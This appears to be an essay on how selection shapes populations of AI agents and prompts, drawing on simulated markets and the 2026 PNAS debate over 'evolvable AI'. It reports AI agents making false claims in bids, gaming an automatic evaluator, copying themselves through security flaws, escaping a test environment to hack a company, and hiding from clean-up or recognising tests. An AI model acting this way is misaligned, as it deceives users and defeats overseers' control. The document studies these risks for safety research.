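In a reciprocal transplant, researchers test each population in its own environment and in the other's. If each population outperforms the other in its own environment, both have adapted to their particular conditions and not just improved in general. The simulated market needs no new experiment for this comparison, because its agents do not know the payment rule and would answer the same way under any other. Each answer earns 100 units. The accuracy market deducts 500 for a wrong answer, and the token market charges 1 unit per token, so the reported averages for the final round are enough to calculate each population's expected profit per agent in both markets.

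| Prompts | Profit per round in the accuracy market | Profit per round in the token market |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | −215 | −210 |
| Evolved in the accuracy market | +70 | −343 |
| Evolved in the token market | −350 | −60 |
| Evolved in the neutral condition | −65 | −283 |

The prompts evolved in each market do far better there than in the other market, where they do worse than the starting prompts did. The token population was still losing money on average after 25 rounds, so selection on token use had not finished.

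Testing adaptation in agents that interact requires moving them into another population, sometimes one from a different generation. Biologists who study hosts and parasites revive stored samples and expose hosts from one date to parasites from the past, present and future. Future parasites should infect those hosts best if adaptations accumulate, but not necessarily if selection merely favours whatever is rare at the moment. The same test would work for bidders and the clients who learn to distrust them, since the prompts from every generation are saved. Another method is to let one side evolve while the other stays fixed, much like the fixed background population that Vallinder and Hughes suggest for their game.

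An experimenter can move an evolved prompt or code to another model to see whether a trait resides in the text or depends on the model. GEPA's prompts mostly kept their gains when moved, but the Darwin Gödel Machine's code did not on Polyglot. Ying and colleagues moved their revised strategies to nine new scenarios but not to new models. If a prompt makes every model lie, copying the text will spread the lying. If it does so only with the model on which it evolved, a company that switches models may lose the trait by accident.

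### A design for testing one claim

Claims about harmful selection often take the form "pricing X raises harmful trait Y", for example that paying agents for contracts raises the share of false statements in their bids. The bidding scenarios of Ying and colleagues are well suited to testing this example, because an auditor can check each bid against the bidder's private profile. The test should measure the share of turns with a false claim rather than the share of sessions, since most sessions already contained one before any revision.

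Each run starts with 20 bidders whose prompts are fresh rewrites of one ancestral prompt. In the priced condition, winners earn money, and after every round the experimenter replaces the two poorest bidders with rewritten copies drawn from the five richest. In the neutral condition, the bidding is identical, but the experimenter chooses the bidders to remove and the parents at random. Neither the bidders nor the rewriting model is told the selection rule or the results. Ten runs in each condition on each of eight base models, ideally from eight developers, make 160 runs. The two conditions should run side by side, so that any unannounced change to a model affects both.

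Before the first run, the experimenters publish their main prediction that, when they restart the final prompts on new scenarios, those from the priced runs will contain more false claims than those from the neutral runs for at least seven of the eight models. If payment made no difference and each model were equally likely to have more false claims in either condition, this would happen 3.5 per cent of the time. The prediction should also name a minimum difference, perhaps ten percentage points, because even a trivial effect can be in the same direction in seven models. A pilot to settle the rewriting instruction and the number of rounds should use a ninth model, and the auditor should not learn which condition a bid came from.

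A competition assay then compares the final prompts from the priced runs with their ancestor. If the final prompts make more false claims but leave no more copies, the increase probably didn't come from adaptation to the payment rule. It could be due to chance, or the rewriting model may alter prompts differently once it starts from the ones that won. If the final prompts do win, the experimenters can delete the sentences that encourage exaggeration and compete the edited prompts against the unedited ones. If the edited prompts do equally well, the false claims were a correlated response. Pricing would still have raised them, but removing them wouldn't put the agents at a disadvantage. Finally, the experimenters run one typical prompt from each run on the seven other models, with 50 scenarios each.

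One run of the donor game with Claude 3.5 Sonnet took about 1,500 model calls and cost $10.21 in 2024, so 160 runs would cost about $1,630. The transplants add 56,000 bids and 56,000 audits, which would cost roughly $760 at the same price per call. Bids are longer than donation decisions, and the competition assays cost extra, but even at ten times the price the runs and transplants would total about $24,000. With Gemini 1.5 Flash, at nine cents a run, the 160 runs would have cost under $15. The estimate holds only for agents that write short texts. One run of the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench takes about two weeks, so 160 runs in sequence would take about six years.

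## How far the results carry over to deployed systems

Even 160 runs on eight models would only show how payment for contracts affects bidders in a simulated market. Whether agents in real markets would change similarly depends on how people copy them and who decides which ones to copy. Several researchers debated this in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in 2026. Both sides accept that AI systems can satisfy Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, but they disagree about how close today's systems, which are rather like farm animals, are to being like wild ones.

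### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warned in PNAS that "evolvable AI", meaning AI systems whose components, learning rules and deployment conditions can undergo Darwinian evolution, may soon emerge. According to their abstract, reprinted by The Living Library, they distinguish two scenarios. In a breeder scenario, humans set the fitness criteria and control reproduction. In an ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes.

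Most laboratory populations of agents fit the breeder scenario. Pilgrim and colleagues wrote the payment rule for their market, and the users of AlphaEvolve write its evaluator. *TerraLingua* and Hintze's poor copiers are closer to an ecosystem because nobody scored the agents, but the researchers still owned the computers and could end a run at any time. The same is true of Tierra, a digital world where small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Parasites and deception evolved there, and Müller, Steels and Szathmáry cite such cases to argue that selfish replication reliably produces cheating even in very simple systems.

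*AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's announcement of the paper, also questions whether breeders can keep control of evolving AI. It contrasts thousands of years of animal breeding, which have made animals easier to control, with AI development, which selects for cognitive ability and should make AI systems better at deceiving people and escaping them. An evolving system needn't be very intelligent to do harm, since the rabies virus manipulates its mammalian hosts without any intelligence.

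Another premise is that any imperfect control selects for whatever escapes it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose 10,000 unauthorised agents each make three copies per round, and a clean-up removes 90 per cent of the copies. An ordinary agent then leaves 0.3 copies on average, while an agent that can hide from the clean-up leaves three. If one agent can hide at the start, there are about 81 agents of each kind after four rounds, and 91 per cent of the population can hide after five.

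But if no agent can hide and no such variant arises, the same clean-up brings the 10,000 agents down to fewer than one after eight rounds. Control has to outpace the appearance of new variants, which is a weaker requirement than the "absolute and complete" control that the three authors recommend. For example, vaccinators eradicated smallpox without reaching everyone.

### The case that AI is domesticated

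Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich argued for a more reassuring view in *The Selfish Machine* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2025). They note that Lewontin's conditions alone don't make a population selfish. Dogs and wheat also evolved by selection, but people decided which of them reproduced. Boudry and Friederich borrow Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea that evolution can be more or less typically Darwinian, and argue that it becomes less so as agents with foresight begin to direct it. Companies, regulators and customers want obedient and helpful AI, so even a ruthless market need not favour selfish systems. They agree with Hendrycks, however, that superintelligent AIs that "go feral" and reproduce without supervision could be a grave danger.

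How far the results carry over to deployed systems depends on who controls reproduction. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* considers an animal domesticated if humans decide with whom it mates, so house cats are only partly domesticated. Language models with downloadable weights may be in a similar position, because their developers choose what to release but can't control what others make from it.

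Müller, Steels and Szathmáry object that control over such models is decentralised. The models are cheap to copy and modify, and many users, hobbyists and competitors influence which variants spread. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that medieval farmers and dog owners also bred animals independently, in their thousands, and produced different breeds because they wanted different things. Boudry argues that if people likewise select AI systems by different criteria, the systems are less likely to all converge on one selfish type.

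This argument is convincing for traits on which buyers differ. But if nearly all buyers prefer the cheapest answer or the most confident bid, their choices have the same effect as selection by a single breeder. In the simulated market, putting a price on tokens was enough to make agents converge on brief, useless replies.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also point out that selection happens at several stages. A company may select for docility, while a platform that uses its model selects for engagement. Suppose the company approves 90 per cent of honest variants and 60 per cent of manipulative ones, and the platform copies an approved manipulative variant 1.7 times as often as an approved honest one. If the two kinds start out equally common, there are then 1.02 manipulative copies for every 0.9 honest ones, so the manipulative kind spreads even though the company selected against it.

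Boudry grants that this could happen but compares it with tobacco companies designing addictive cigarettes. He blames the harm on people who want profit, not on blind evolution. He is right about the blame, but the people doing the selecting often don't want the harmful trait. Soubki and colleagues rewarded only correct answers and got a model that deferred to wrong suggestions. Human control over copying protects well against drives that no human would select for, but much less well against traits that accompany what humans do select for.

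The two sides also disagree about intelligence. Boudry notes that chess programs have far surpassed grandmasters without becoming harder to control. This shows that ability doesn't always bring a desire for power, but a chess program can only choose moves on a board. An agent with a browser and a command line has more ways to evade control, whether or not it wants anything. How much harder agents become to control as their ability rises has to be measured. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), a magazine version of Boudry's argument, does endorse the biologists' complaint that the debate about AI risk focuses too much on the threshold of human-level intelligence.

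### Testing, deception and escape

PNAS published a condensed version of Boudry's objections as a letter in July 2026. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered that even controlled breeding can go wrong, because people have to judge complex systems by their behaviour and tests easily miss rare catastrophic failures. An agent that fails disastrously once in 100,000 tasks has a 90 per cent chance of completing 10,000 test tasks without such a failure, but if a company then gave it a million tasks a day, it would fail disastrously ten times a day on average.

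In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry accepts that breeders of AI will select by outward traits, but says that dog breeders did so for millennia without understanding genetics. His comparison leaves out scale, because a company can run the same flawed agent for millions of customers on the day it is released, while a breeder who misjudges a dog gets one bad litter.

Boudry's stronger point is that a deployed language model gains nothing evolutionarily from deception. In biology, false signals help deceivers or their genes leave more copies, but he argues that a deployed model's future propagation doesn't depend on how well it deceives anyone. In his view, models trained on human writing merely continue a story in which deception makes sense. This fits the bidding experiment of Ying and colleagues, in which agents lied from the start and nobody copied the winners.

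However, whether a model's propagation depends on deception can change. If vendors copy the prompts that win contracts, and false claims help to win them, the prompts' spread depends on deception, which is the kind of stake Boudry describes. He gives an example in his earlier essay, where he writes that deception lowers a model's fitness because laboratories retrain models that show it and select against it in later releases. If so, a model's prospects depend on whether testers notice its deception, and variants that deceive undetected do better than those that are caught.

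Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, supports Boudry's conclusion with a different argument. Organisms have drives towards survival because natural selection eliminated those without them, whereas a language model takes its goals from users' prompts and doesn't have to maintain itself. This is a good reason not to expect a current model to seek power for its own sake. The argument applies less to traits that spread without any drive. In most of the token-market runs, the prompts that told agents to be silent replaced all the others, although they had no drives.

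Müller and colleagues also cite reports that AI systems have copied themselves without explicit instructions, some of them by exploiting security flaws in other computers. They concede that evolution didn't produce these abilities, but argue that they make an ecosystem possible. Readers of Boudry's second essay made a similar objection, pointing to a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the company Hugging Face. Such an escape removes the human control that domestication depends on. It leads to evolution only if escaped copies persist, differ in heritable ways and make copies of their own. As Hintze found, exact copies of a system's weights don't differ in heritable ways, though the copies' instructions and memories might.

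The consequences of an escape are even less certain. Boudry expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which neither side has won in decades. He adds that parasites rarely exterminate their hosts. That pattern may not hold for a competitor, which doesn't necessarily need its rivals to survive, and the HUN-REN Centre's announcement describes feral AI as competing with people for resources. Boudry mentions that humans drove several large animals to extinction, but treats this as an exception because the animals were no match for human intelligence. For now, AI systems also depend on people to run power stations and make chips, much as parasites depend on their hosts.

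Both sides want to ban the release of self-replicating agents, so they differ less on policy than their language suggests. Müller and colleagues cite the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty doesn't justify delaying precautions when the damage may be irreversible. Boudry replies that the principle leaves out the harm of forgoing a technology. His example is the governments that suspended a COVID vaccine over blood clots, although the disease caused far more of them.

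### What people copy in deployment

Some of the disagreement over whether deployed models evolve comes from different ideas of what is being copied. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) argues that modern AI systems already meet the conditions for evolution, because people copy models, models vary, and some variants get more use than others. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, describes language models as systems that persist without descent. Developers retrain them and keep the improvements, but the models don't reproduce independently.

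The Price equation fits both descriptions. If each version of a company's model has exactly one successor, all change comes from retraining. When the company trains several candidates and releases one, it selects among them. When users switch companies, the shares of the existing models change, as in the population of Willis and colleagues, but the users' choices create no new variants.

System prompts, tool settings and adapters (small sets of added weights that change how a model behaves) are closer than the underlying models to the heritable units in the experiments. People can easily copy and freely alter them. Results about evolving prompts should therefore carry over better to the templates people use to build agents than to the few large models those agents run on.

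Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose five properties for judging whether a deployed system could evolve. None of the laboratory populations has all five in full.

| Property | Simulated market | Darwin Gödel Machine | *TerraLingua* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creates new instances by itself | No, the experimenters do | In part: agents write offspring when the system picks them | Yes, inside the grid world |
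| Passes on lasting changes | System prompt | Code, tools and prompts | Personality numbers |
| Produces variation | A model rewrites prompts | Agents edit code | Random changes |
| Faces selection | Profit | Benchmark scores | Food and lifespan |
| Has access to outside systems | No | Commands and files on test tasks | No |

An ecosystem scenario would need agents that can both reproduce by themselves and reach outside systems. Experiments that separate these two properties are safer, but they can't show how the two interact.

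Rana and Singh also cite Continual Harness, a system in which an agent refines its own prompt, skills and memory during one continuous run. This is self-revision, which would lead to selection only if people copied the revised agent in place of others. Telling the two apart in deployment requires knowing which version descends from which. Rana and Singh would require developers of high-impact agents to record this lineage for prompts, memories, tools, adapters and settings. With these records and a measurement of some trait in each version, a researcher could apply the Price equation to a real market, but the proposal includes no such data.

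### Speed, strength and the buyer's ability to check

The laboratory results came from fast and severe selection. Outside the laboratory, agents succeed or fail partly because of price, reputation and existing contracts, which have little to do with their prompts. These factors weaken the covariance between a prompt's traits and its number of copies.

Suppose a dishonest prompt starts with 1 per cent of a market and is copied 10 per cent more than its rivals each time firms revise their prompts. It would reach half of the market after about 48 revisions, which takes eleven months if firms revise weekly and four years if they revise monthly. By then a new underlying model may well have changed how the prompt works. By contrast, with the win rates from the bidding experiment, the revised instructions took over in three generations.

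Population size also matters, because chance has much more influence when firms choose among ten large models than among many thousands of prompts. This is another reason to expect selection to be clearest among prompts and settings.

The direction of selection depends heavily on whether buyers can tell good work from bad. The two simulated markets are the extremes, with one checking every answer and the other none. Most real buyers are somewhere in between. Suppose that an answer earns 1 unit, that buyers check a share q of answers, and that a wrong answer which a buyer catches costs the agent 4 units. An agent that answers wrongly at no cost then earns on average

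(1 − q) × 1 − q × 4 = 1 − 5q

A small difference in how often buyers check answers can change whether careful or careless agents earn more. A careful agent that is always right but uses c units of computing earns 1 − c. The careless agent earns more whenever c is greater than 5q, where q is the share of answers that buyers check. If careful work uses 0.3 units, the careless agent earns more when buyers check 5 per cent of answers (0.75 against 0.70) and less when they check 10 per cent (0.50 against 0.70).

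Selection should make coding agents more reliable at whatever their users test, because it is easy to check whether a program runs or crashes. It protects legal clients much less, because flaws in legal advice may appear only when someone sues years later. Delay has a similar effect to infrequent checking, because a bad prompt can spread through many rounds of copying before the first complaint.

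### Assumptions that fail outside the laboratory

In most of the experiments, every agent in a population ran on one model. A deployed prompt may run on several, and users edit it for their own purposes. This could favour prompts that work tolerably everywhere over prompts that work extremely well in one setting. Biologists call the corresponding effect the survival of the flattest. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, reviews a simple model of it, in which a population on a fitness peak grows in the long run by the factor

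λ = f × (2 / (2 + ν + √(ν² + 4ν)))^(d/2)

Here f is the height of the peak, d is the number of dimensions in which variants differ, and ν is the squared ratio of the typical mutation's size to the width of the peak. In two dimensions, a high, narrow peak with f = 2 and ν = 1 gives λ = 0.76, and a lower, broader one with f = 1.2 and ν = 0.01 gives λ = 1.09. The population on the lower peak wins because its offspring stay on the peak when they mutate. According to Harris, experiments on viruses have confirmed the effect. The formula assumes that mutations have no preferred direction, which fits users' miscellaneous edits better than the edits of a model told to improve a prompt.

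Generations also overlap in deployment, and systems can inherit from other lineages. Open Forum compares AI systems with bacteria that take up genes from different lineages, since an AI system could find and incorporate code written by others. People can likewise copy one useful sentence from a competitor's prompt. Copying single sentences would separate harmful ones from useful ones more often than copying whole prompts does, but it would also let a successful trick spread between populations that never compete.

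Unlike the agents in the simulated market, deployed agents may receive feedback, read their own records or know how their developers test them, so they can revise their own behavior before selection has any effect. Pilgrim and colleagues' design is right for isolating selection because it leaves out this self-revision, but for the same reason it probably underestimates how quickly a population of deployed agents could change.

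Finally, deployment may require distinctions that training didn't. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026) proves this for an idealised language model with fixed weights. The model loses nothing in training by treating two states of the world as the same if the training text never distinguishes them. Suppose the two states are equally likely, and users later ask a question whose answer is "yes" 90 per cent of the time in one state and 10 per cent in the other. A model that distinguishes the states has an average prediction error of 0.47 bits. A model that treats them as the same can do no better than give "yes" a probability of 50 per cent, so its error is 1 bit, though both models did equally well in training.

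Dalla Riva tested the theory on very small experimental models trained on translations of three books, and doesn't claim that they represent current commercial systems. The result is about what a model represents and doesn't directly concern evolved prompts. Still, it gives a reason to expect trouble when people select agents on a benchmark that is simpler than the work the agents will do. Selection can't preserve a distinction that the benchmark never tests, and any pressure towards simplicity will tend to remove it.

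### What microbes suggest about transfer

Antibiotic resistance illustrates how far laboratory results can be extrapolated. Laboratory selection is a good guide to the tendency of bacteria to evolve resistance when exposed to a drug, but a poorer guide to how they become resistant. A population grown from a single cell in a sealed flask can become resistant only through its own mutations, while bacteria in a hospital can also acquire resistance genes from other species. To predict this kind of gene transfer, an experimenter would have to put other species in the flask.

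A similar example comes from the dispute over evolvable AI, in which Müller, Steels and Szathmáry asked whether AI was approaching a "Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the COVID virus came from a lineage with a very long history of selection in the wild. The three replied that all conceivable routes to new animal-borne diseases had been known before the pandemic, and that stricter regulation could have constrained them. Boudry doubts this, since many epidemiologists had considered influenza viruses the most likely source of a pandemic and nobody had foreseen the particular mutations. People can foresee a pandemic without knowing which virus will cause it or when.

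Rewarding deployed agents for answers nobody checks will probably make them worse at answering, but there is little reason to expect their accuracy to fall to 10 per cent or the same phrases about silence to appear in companies' prompts.

Experiments on agents have one advantage over experiments on bacteria. Laboratory bacteria differ from their wild relatives, but an experimenter can test the same model that companies deploy. Only the customers and the market rules are simulated, so replacing the simulated customers with people, as El and Zou did in one test, removes a large part of the difference between experiment and deployment.

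### When AI systems design their successors

Farms and wild populations both differ from a case in which AI systems write their own successors while people decide which ones get to run. Harris has developed a mathematical theory of this case. Let f_m be the computing power that people allocate to the descendants of program m, and let Q_nm be the probability that m's successor is program n. If y_m(t) is the amount of program m in generation t, then

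y_n(t + 1) = Σ_m Q_nm f_m y_m(t)

People choose the fitness function f, but the programs themselves determine Q, the probabilities that each program produces each possible successor. Because an AI system could design a successor very different from itself, Harris models the possible programs as an infinite tree in which no line of descent returns to an earlier program. The Darwin Gödel Machine is the nearest laboratory equivalent, although its archive lets old agents reproduce again.

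In this theory fitness doesn't have to increase. If every program designs exactly one successor and each successor is worse than the last, selection can't prevent the decline because there is never more than one variant. A program's long-run success depends on its lineage exponent, the average factor by which its line of descendants grows per generation. Suppose program A has a fitness of 2 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program B has a fitness of 1 and all its descendants have 1.2. A's line is twice as large as B's after one generation but then stops growing, and B's line overtakes it after five generations. The Huxley-Gödel Machine similarly evaluates an agent by all its descendants.

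Fitness converges to the highest value that any reachable program attains or approaches if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed probability η of producing a "locked" copy. A locked copy has the same fitness as its parent and only ever copies itself. If η is 0.1 and the highest fitness is 2, at least a tenth of the fittest unlocked programs' offspring are locked in each generation, so the unlocked programs multiply by a factor of at most 1.8. Locked copies with a fitness of 1.9 grow faster and eventually displace them.

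In Harris's equations, the amount of a program can be arbitrarily small, so every reachable program eventually appears and the best ones win. This might not happen in a small population. Perfect copiers like Hintze's, which could no longer improve, can crowd out everything else in a population of 100 before a better program arises.

Even if a population converges to the highest fitness, people benefit only if the fittest programs are useful. Harris treats a program's usefulness as uncertain and writes μ(f) for the average usefulness of programs with fitness f. If μ is continuous and has upper and lower limits, the population's expected usefulness approaches μ at the highest reachable fitness. In the token market, that usefulness was low because the most profitable prompts gave useless answers. The result fails if a single bad program can do unlimited harm, since a tiny share of such programs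 can outweigh any benefit from the rest.

Harris also concludes that if fooling human evaluators adds to fitness on top of real capability, evolution will select for both. For example, a program that gets 5 units of fitness from capability and 2 from deception will outgrow an honest program that gets 6 from capability. Harris suggests basing reproduction on well-defined computational tasks rather than human judgement.

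That would remove the reward for persuading an evaluator, but it wouldn't be enough by itself. A token count is objective, but selecting on it ruined accuracy, and an agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine gamed an automatic evaluator. The task also has to measure what people want, and for much work no such task exists.

The theory omits communication between AI systems and assumes that programs don't adjust their designs in response to other programs or people. It therefore can't describe agents that learn to recognise a test, or clients who stop trusting bidders after repeated false claims. The PNAS authors expect the first kind of adaptation to defeat human control, while Boudry expects people and well-behaved AI systems to keep up with it.
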